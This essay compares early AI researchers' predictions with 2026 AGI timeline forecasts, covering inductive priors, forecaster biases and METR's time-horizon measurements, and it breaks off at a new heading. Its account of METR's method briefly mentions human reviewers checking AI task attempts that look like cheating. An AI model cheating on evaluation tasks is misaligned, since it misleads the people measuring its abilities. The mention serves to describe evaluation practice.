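# Do Short AGI Timelines Repeat the Errors of 1960s AI Optimism?

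## What did AI researchers predict in the 1960s, and what do forecasters predict now?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. People have tried to predict its arrival for about as long as AI has been a field. In the best-known early forecasts, made from 1957 onward, several of the field's founders, including Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky, publicly predicted that machines would match the human mind within a few decades and reach some milestones within ten years. Machines did not match the human mind in that time. In the 2020s many forecasters again expect AGI soon, and skeptics reply that the field has made this mistake before. Judging that comparison requires knowing what people actually predicted in both periods, and popular accounts of the early forecasts are not always reliable.

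AGI forecasts are hard to compare because they use different definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that can equal or surpass people at most economically valuable work across many fields. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a stricter standard that requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Requiring "every" task instead of "most" can move a forecast later by many years. "Short timelines" are forecasts that AGI is likely within about five years of when the forecast is made. Hardly any of the genuine forecasts from the 1960s were short in this sense.

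### The ten-year predictions of 1957

On November 14, 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the text as *Heuristic Problem Solving* and presented its content as their joint work.

Operations research uses mathematics to decide how to run organizations, including how much to produce and in what order. Simon told its practitioners that they had so far dealt with well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known and feasible procedure. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has a different kind of problem, because the answer is in words and nobody can write down a formula for a good policy. Most of the important decisions in a firm are closer to this, and the speakers said computers had begun to solve such problems too. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long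 stretches of the address, including the evidence. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, by Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon, discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the counterpoint of Palestrina, and others designed small electric motors or played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon warned the audience that successful programs of this sort were "still very few".

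Four predictions for the next ten years followed. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. The chess prediction is by far the easiest to check, because the result of a championship doesn't depend on judgments of importance or beauty.

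Simon's closest statement to a forecast of AGI came immediately afterward. He said there were now in the world "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had ever taken on. He gave no date. Luke Muehlhauser, who went back to the original sources of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, infers from the surrounding sentences that Simon expected highly general systems within a few decades, though he acknowledges that Simon's meaning is unclear (Muehlhauser 2016). That seems a fair reading, but it is still an inference. Quoting the address as a promise of human-level AI by 1967 wrongly applies the ten-year deadline for the four milestones to this undated sentence.

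The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote to the journal within months to object. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized the complaint as saying their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered it point by point.

### Simon in 1960, Minsky in 1961 and 1967

In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." This is probably the most quoted of the early forecasts, but most people who repeat it leave out what he said next. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of the rougher parts of the environment. He had in mind some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some problem solving that no one could reduce to a program, and services that depend on meeting face to face. He expected people to do somewhat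 less of an organization's daily work and somewhat more of the maintenance of the system that did that work.

Comparative advantage, an idea from the economics of trade, depends on who is relatively better at each task. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) gives the textbook case of someone who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work. Leaving all the secretarial work to the colleague can still be worthwhile if the first person's lead is larger in management. The same would apply to a machine and a human worker.

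Muehlhauser takes the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was talking about HLMI. He seems half right. People can keep a comparative advantage even if machines beat them at everything, so the passage is consistent with Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do. But Simon never said that machines would do everything more cheaply, which HLMI requires. By the looser definition of AGI, the sentence is an AGI forecast with a deadline of 1980, and it was wrong.

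Simon was more careful in a second essay from 1960, on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. He credited humans with three lasting strengths: a flexible, general-purpose ability to solve problems, flexible use of their hands and senses, and legs that could carry them over rough ground to wherever they were needed. The economist Langlois thinks this essay has held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known predictions about AI research, which people still cite as a warning.

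Minsky, who with John McCarthy was among the most prominent of the younger founders, said in 1961 that he was very optimistic and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky was 33 at the time and lived until 2016. Because he said only "may", this was a weak forecast, and machines' failure to surpass us by any given date would not strictly refute it.

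By 1967 Minsky had dropped the hedge and made a much stronger forecast than in 1961. He listed what machines could already do: play games and learn to play them, work on abstract mathematics that did not involve numbers, and deal with expressions in ordinary language. He was now convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that means the 1990s. This is probably the best single forecast to compare with today's, because a leading researcher published it under his own name and it covers intellect in general. Others were bolder, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1962 guessed that machines good enough to set off an explosion in science would arrive in 1978. Muehlhauser also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's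 report that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping for a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Moravec wrote this 25 years later, so it deserves less weight than the printed forecasts.

### The quotation in *Life*

Minsky denied making the most extravagant prediction attributed to him. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article quotes Minsky as saying "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself, and soon after that its powers would be "incalculable". Other researchers supposedly thought this timeline a little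 wishful and said it would take 15 years.

Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and according to two histories that Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a rebuttal. Decades later he told an interviewer that the quotation was "made up". The article's errors are better evidence against the quotation than his denial, since he had reason to disown a failed forecast. Darrach misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He claims that with the right devices and some advance instructions the robot could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor. The article opens with an eyewitness scene in which the robot searches several rooms, moves a ramp into place and pushes a block off a platform. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that the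 team had been switching between computer systems throughout the visit and had demonstrated nothing. He also complained that the article contained direct quotations that were imaginary or taken out of context.

None of this shows what Minsky privately expected in 1970. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but his earliest endorsement of it that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981. The *Life* quotation is the least reliably sourced of the famous early forecasts of general intelligence, so it is safest to leave it out and rely on the 1967 statement. That affects the comparison with today, because the quotation's "three to eight years" is the only one of those forecasts that resembles the short timelines of the 2020s.

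### How far other researchers agreed

Some researchers were less optimistic than Simon and Minsky. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, gave a cautious account of what computers could do, and McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky then offered some bets on what computers would eventually manage, including that an existing IBM machine could read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the field's first gathering, the Dartmouth Conference of 1956, largely sided with Pierce. In 1963 Shannon discussed whether machines might become smarter than people and take over, and called it a bridge a long way off, "if we ever have to cross it at all." In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported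 an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He reckoned that this left about five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

These are the views of individuals, as are the optimistic predictions. Muehlhauser points out that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast, and that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to put it in writing. He examined a collection of 65 published forecasts, only five of which were made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists. The famous quotations may therefore come from the more optimistic researchers in a field where most published no forecast.

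The only survey from near the period lends this some support. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. It asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. In Muehlhauser's tabulation, which rounds the figures, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said later than that. The median respondent expected it to take about half a century, until around 2022.

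The poll was crude. AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts, notes on its *Michie Survey* page that the published account gives almost no detail of the method, and that it is unclear whether Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. They also had only about five dates to choose from, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* suggests that a person who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Even so, the median estimate was not much more optimistic than the answers experts gave four decades later.

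A larger difficulty is that the poll was taken in 1972, after the field had already had several disappointments. The same people might have given earlier dates if asked in 1960. The poll shows that opinion was divided at the end of the optimistic period, but the evidence of division when Simon and Minsky made their forecasts comes from Bellman, Pierce, Shannon and a few others.

### What came of the predictions

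The disappointments began with translation. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text "and none is in immediate prospect", and the US government cancelled its funding for such projects. Michie later called the interpretation of language "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks could not do, after which funding for that line of work nearly disappeared. The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities on the basis of a 1973 report by James Lighthill, and around the same time DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced its spending on AI. Historians differ on how severe this first "AI winter" was. Nils Nilsson, who had helped lead the Shakey project, counted 1975 as the start of a boom.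 But the historians Muehlhauser read do agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be. A 1977 article quotes McCarthy as expecting the work to take anywhere from five to 500 years.

The ten-year chess prediction fell due in November 1967. It came true almost thirty years late, on May 11, 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*. Many early researchers had also believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding human thought. They were wrong, since Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, and chess was therefore a poor milestone for general intelligence. Conversable Economist concludes that the people with the most imagination and expertise in a field may understate its difficulties, but grants that the failure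 of the optimism of 1957 does not show later optimism to be baseless.

### Forecasts current in late 2026

Forecasters today can look back on the 1960s predictions, and the careful ones say exactly what they are predicting, but they are predicting different things. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of how forecasters revised their predictions that November, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between the time until a system with given capabilities exists, the time until it has effects in the physical world, and the time until humans drop out of AI research or lose the power to change course.

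The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached roughly when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human team in the world and have no AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Only the second resembles AGI, and it is a higher bar than the usual definition. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

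The other entries in the table come from Sarma and colleagues, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil. Sarma and colleagues report the range that leaders of the frontier AI companies, among others, have in mind. They also report the results of the most recent large expert survey as of early 2026, which Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in 2023 and published in October 2025. Patel said he had changed his mind in the November 2026 essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Erdil gave a more distant forecast two weeks later in a debate that Patel published, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

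| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What the forecast is about | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in the survey by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI: machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same survey | 2023 | Full automation of labor, including its economic deployment | Median 2116 |
| Leaders of frontier AI companies, according to Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI | Within one to four years, so about 2027 to 2030 |
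| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 10, 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 13, 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 27, 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% chance before 2029 |
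| Ege Erdil | November 27, 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The medians in the two survey rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart, because one question was about machines that could do every task and the other was about an economy that had actually handed all its labor over to machines. Sarma and colleagues note that even with the definition fixed, changing how the question is framed can move the answers by ten to 15 years. The survey is also old for this subject. Its median for HLMI was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022, so researchers may no longer say 2047.

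But definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, come to very different conclusions. Mowshowitz shares much of the AI Futures Project's outlook but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, while the project's forecasters put it above one half. Erdil gives a lower probability, 20%, for expert-beating AI before 2029.

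Simon allowed twenty years for machines that could do any work, and Minsky allowed a generation, or in 1961 a lifetime. The AI Futures Project, Patel and the company leaders now predict one to four years, so if they are repeating the old mistake, they are doing so with much nearer deadlines. Erdil's median of 2040 is fourteen years away, and the survey's 2047 was 24 years away when the researchers answered. These are closer to Simon's and Minsky's timelines, although neither would count as a short timeline.

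## How much should past failure count against a new forecast?

Skeptics about short timelines make two arguments from the failures of the 1960s, often together. The first is that earlier predictions of AGI failed, so new ones are probably wrong too. The second is that whatever misled Simon and Minsky still misleads forecasters now. A person can accept one argument and reject the other. If the early forecasts failed only because computers were too slow, for example, the track record would be just as bad, but faster computers would have removed the cause of the failures.

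### Who holds which argument

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argues both from the record of past failures and from their causes. In an essay on mistaken predictions, he wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and in the 1980s, "and I believe again now". He then described seven ways of thinking that lead forecasters astray. One is to imagine magic. If a future machine is so far from present technology that nobody knows how it would work, nobody knows its limits either, and people credit it with powers that no one can disprove.

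In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) described a cycle of "AI springs", when apparent breakthroughs bring confident predictions and money, followed by AI winters. She judged that the cycle was likely to continue and traced the overconfidence to four fallacies: that success at a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence, that what is easy for humans will be easy for machines, that a program has the abilities suggested by the words its makers use for it, and that intelligence doesn't need a body.

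Gary Marcus, a psychologist and another prominent skeptic, is harder to place. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. The AI Futures Project did disagree in its November 2026 forecasts. Someone could make Marcus's forecast without considering the 1960s at all.

Six possible causes of the early errors need testing. Forecasters had little evidence beyond a handful of early programs. Their computers were weak. The programs worked in toy domains, small artificial worlds such as a table of blocks, where a program can succeed without meeting the demands of the real world. Researchers misleadingly named parts of their programs after human abilities that the parts may not have had. Unforeseen obstacles, such as the difficulty of giving a machine common sense, lay between the first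 results and the goal. Researchers also had financial and reputational incentives to promise a lot.

### Seventy years without success

The induction from past failure doesn't depend on any of these causes. It is an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, while an inside view works from the details of the case at hand. The cases treated as similar are called the reference class, and choosing them is the hard part. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson mentions one suggestion from his reviewers for this class, very hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon, of which only the last has been achieved.

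The simplest calculation avoids the choice by using only the field's own record. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which he devised to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* trials with no successes, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

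Suppose each year of AI research since the 1956 Dartmouth Conference counts as a trial. After 70 failures, the chance of failing again next year is 71/72, the year after that 72/73, and so on. The chance of failing for ten more years is the product of the first ten of these fractions, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

Davidson objects that the rule starts far too high. Before any trials, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which is more optimistic than Simon ever was. Anyone who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have started lower. He therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability that the forecaster has to choose and defend. If that probability is 1/*N*, his preferred version of the model gives a chance of 1/(*N* + *n*) for the next year after *n*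 failures.

His central choice is 1/300, or an even chance of success within about 300 years. He chose it by comparing several reference classes. Scientific fields that pursued an ambitious but feasible technology have a good record, and the 11 successes he lists took a median of 75 years, though a list of successes is a biased sample. About one in 170 notable mathematical conjectures is resolved each year. Developments that transform work and society are so rare that he would not set the figure above 1/130. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His definition of AGI is also demanding, since the system must do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

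Davidson's formula gives these results for a few starting points:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first ten years of research | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure should sharply lower the forecast of someone who began with Laplace's optimism. They hardly change the forecast of someone who began at 1/300, because that person never expected success by now. Their ten-year chance drops only from 3.2% to 2.6%. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a low chance of AGI soon. Someone who gets a very low probability from this model must have believed from the outset that AGI would take centuries.

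The calculation gives short timelines a low starting probability. Over five years, Laplace's rule gives 5/76, under 7%, and Davidson's central choice gives 5/374, a little over 1%. To raise the first figure to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence about 14 times as likely to turn up if AGI is near as if it is not. Raising the second to 50% takes evidence about 74 times as likely. That is a demanding requirement, but people do encounter evidence that strong, and the model excludes all of it by design, including how capable present systems are and how fast they are improving. Davidson thought in 2021 that this omission made the model's near-term figures too high, since the best systems were then nowhere near AGI, but it would make them too low once systems came close.

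A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, raised the more basic objection that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson grants that research is not literally a series of identical trials. He also tried models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence, so that the yearly chance of AGI starts near zero, climbs and later declines. After a few decades, the yearly chances in these models were within a factor of two of those in the simple version. The choice of first-trial probability makes a much bigger difference.

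### Counting computing power instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for research effort. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and spending on the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million, the estimated cost for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020, to between $100 million and $100 billion. Those changes would produce a great many trials in 16 years. Looking ahead from 2020, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he defined trials by calendar year and 15% when he defined them by computing power.

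Part of that rise comes instead from the choice of start date. When the count began in 1956, the estimate based on computing power was only about 10%. To reach 15%, Davidson put half the weight on a much later start, when developers could first afford roughly the computing power of a human brain. That later start excludes earlier failures. Excluding them may well be right, but it is no longer pure induction, because it assumes that weak computers caused those failures, which is a claim from the second argument.

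Under another of Davidson's assumptions, past failure raises the chance of success. Suppose the computation needed to develop AGI lies between what it would take to run and debug a brain-sized program for two weeks and an estimate of all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. If every tenfold step between these limits is equally likely to be the one that suffices, each step that fails raises the chance for the next, just as each empty drawer makes the next more likely to hold a key known to be in one of ten. Even with a 20% chance set aside for needing more than the upper limit, Davidson got a 15% to 29% chance of AGI by 2036. The same failures can therefore lower or raise the chance of success, depending on why one believes they happened.

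### How many false alarms were there?

The years without AGI are evidence about how hard it is to build, while failed predictions are evidence about how far to trust the people who make them. Muehlhauser found that these predictions came in something closer to a single large wave than the unbroken run skeptics often describe. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the first failure. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended trends in computing power to the estimated level of the human brain.

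The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems rather than AGI. Companies were buying these programs, which apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow job. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Many other expert systems disappointed. Mitchell counts the period as another cycle of optimism and disappointment, and notes that an American government program then also paid for work toward general AI. Muehlhauser agrees that the evidence is mixed. He also found forecasts that the collection had missed, so three is a minimum. Even so, expert systems were built for narrow jobs, so their failures are poor examples of broken promises of AGI.

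How much past failure should count depends on how many failures there have been. If each wave of AGI optimism is a trial, Laplace's rule gives the next wave a one-in-three chance of being right after one failure and a one-in-four chance after two. These estimates aren't reliable, but they are much less damning than "it has always been wrong" suggests.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, give better evidence that the forecasters were guessing. They took 95 predictions made since 1950 and reduced each to a single year for the arrival of human-level AI. In 34 of them, that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern. They found no support for the rival theory that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check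 fell within five years of that point.

Their best-known result, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. AI Impacts, in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert made it. Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then re-sorted the forecasts by type of forecaster. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of forecasts by AGI researchers, 47% by futurists and 27% by other AI researchers. The data were very sparse, but the clustering still appeared in all three groups.

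If people tend to say "about twenty years" in whatever decade they are asked, their dates carry little information about AGI, which is a good reason to distrust them. But this habit also weakens the inference that new forecasts will fail because past ones did, since many failed forecasts produced by one habit are not many independent tests. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the uncertainty around any date should be much wider, which makes room for early dates as well as late ones. The habit also can't explain the forecasts of one to four years that company leaders now make, though those may be wrong for other reasons.

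### "This time is different"

Defenders of short timelines also reply that failed forecasts preceded technologies that did eventually arrive. For example, Brooks (1988), in the magazine column *AI: great expectations*, listed a 1949 vision of machines as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists among the field's inflated hopes. He also cited a Stanford professor who had supposedly predicted in 1962 that people would soon program computers by talking to neural networks in English. When he republished the column in 2025, Brooks observed that machine stenographers and translators now exist and that language models do write programs on request. He had also gone back to the professor's paper, and he admitted that he had overstated its claim.

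Self-driving cars followed a similar course. Mitchell opened her 2021 paper with promises that they would be everywhere by 2020. In August 2026, Brooks wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that one had let him out at the wrong place in San Francisco, where the operator Waymo had licenses for about 4,000 of them.

These cases show that a technology can still arrive after forecasts of it have failed, but they give less support to the claim that AGI will arrive by 2030. Brooks still thinks the predictions of 1949 and 1962 were unwarranted at the time, since fulfilling them took decades of research and enormously more computing power, and he is right that the forecasters could not have known the date. The list also leaves out technologies that never arrived. For example, every company formed to commercialize the Hyperloop, a proposed system of high-speed travel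 through tubes, has shut down. Failed forecasts precede both successes and flops, so on their own they are weak evidence of which will follow.

Skeptics reply that people in every boom thought theirs was the exception. In his 2025 commentary, Brooks wrote that each new set of enthusiasts sincerely believes it has cracked AI for good. When a reader of the 2026 essay suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, a commenter, evidently Brooks, replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that everyone in his examples had made it. His habit of expecting delay has served him well. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his 2018 forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel had held up, and that he had if anything been a little too optimistic.

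Brooks is right that conviction is not evidence, because people felt it just as strongly when they were wrong. But much of his record concerns how fast products spread. He estimates that software takes 20 years or more to scale up and that a technology needs over 50 to reshape an economy. AGI could exist long before it was widely used or had changed the economy. A rule of expecting failure because of past failure would also have missed the success of neural networks. By Brooks's account, they took some sixty years to get from the first working designs to today's language models, and people wrote them off many times along the way. In 1988 he noted that researchers who remembered the first failure, in the 1960s, seemed less taken with the revival than newcomers did. Their caution was justified for another two decades, until neural networks overtook older methods at labeling images in 2012.

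So the case has to depend mainly on the second argument. The track record is a good reason to start from a low probability and to give no weight to confidence alone. It can't settle whether today's evidence justifies a higher probability, and even deciding which failures to count depends on what caused them. Claims about causes can also change with the facts. In 2017 Brooks supported his doubts about self-improving AI by noting that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. In 2025 he listed writing programs among the more consistently successful uses of language models. He might answer that writing code is not the same as understanding it, which is also testable. Laplace's rule, by contrast, gives a ten-year chance of AGI of 12.3% this year and 12.2% next year, regardless of any progress short of AGI.

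## Is extrapolating a measured trend a different method from what Simon and Minsky did?

Simon's 1957 address and Minsky's 1967 forecast both started from a handful of working programs. Neither included a measurement of how fast programs were improving or a calculation of the date based on those programs. Both were inside-view judgments, in which an expert looked at the work so far and estimated how much remained.

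Many forecasters in the 2020s fit a curve to a series of measurements and work out when the curve will reach a chosen level. Moravec did something similar with computing power decades ago, but the newer series track what AI systems can do instead of how fast their hardware runs. This is a different method from Simon's, and a better one, since other people can check the data and repeat the calculation. But forecasters still have to judge which level would count as AGI and whether the curve will keep its shape, because the data don't determine either, and the dates depend heavily on those judgments.

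### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures each system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon indicates how difficult those tasks are, not how long the system can work alone, because AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

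METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of any one very slow attempt. When METR lacks reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. The hired professionals start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less.

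The AI system then attempts each task six times, with tools that let it act on a computer. METR scores the attempts automatically, and human reviewers check the ones that look like cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the system's horizon, the curve can be written as

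P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Fitting finds the values of *h* and β that best match the results. With a larger β, the probability of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The probability is 80% when *t* = *h* × 2^(−ln 4/β). With a β of 0.6, for example, a system with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about one hour.

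A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend:

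*H*(*T*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*T*/*D*)

Here *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *T* is the time since then, and *D* is the doubling time. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fit much better than either.

### Doubling times and recent values

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports these doubling times:

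| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the original estimates for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time is therefore about seven months, and the doubling time since 2023 is a little over four. Both columns cover mostly the same models, so changing the tasks was enough to shorten the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. Estimates fell for two old versions of GPT-4 and rose for several newer models, which made the trend line steeper.

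Errors in the human times seem to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

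Each doubling of the time a task takes people may also not make it harder for AI systems by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best horizons passed through this easier range in 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

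It can't account for all of it, as the recent values show. The first five rows of the table come from METR's January 2026 estimates, made before METR corrected its fitting in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra is a forecaster who now works at METR.

| Model | Developer | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
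| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | OpenAI | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | OpenAI | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Both models' horizons lie above Fithian's flat stretch, and a rise from one hour to 12 hours in that time means the horizon doubled every three to three and a half months. If the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval, the horizon would still have doubled about every five months, faster than the long-run trend.

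More recent values are less certain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information on METR's November 2026 update. According to that report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Forecasters who extrapolate a measured series can quickly find out when they are wrong. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled having found some reasonably compelling arguments for an eight-hour horizon by then, which hadn't happened. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 historically, so progress was faster but without a very large jump. Cotra made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she extended the trend, added a little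 for recent acceleration, and gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, the result for Claude Opus 4.6 had convinced her that this was much too low. Simon's ten-year predictions were not based on a series of this kind, so a reader in 1959 had no comparable way to tell whether they were on course.

### From 16 hours to a work-year

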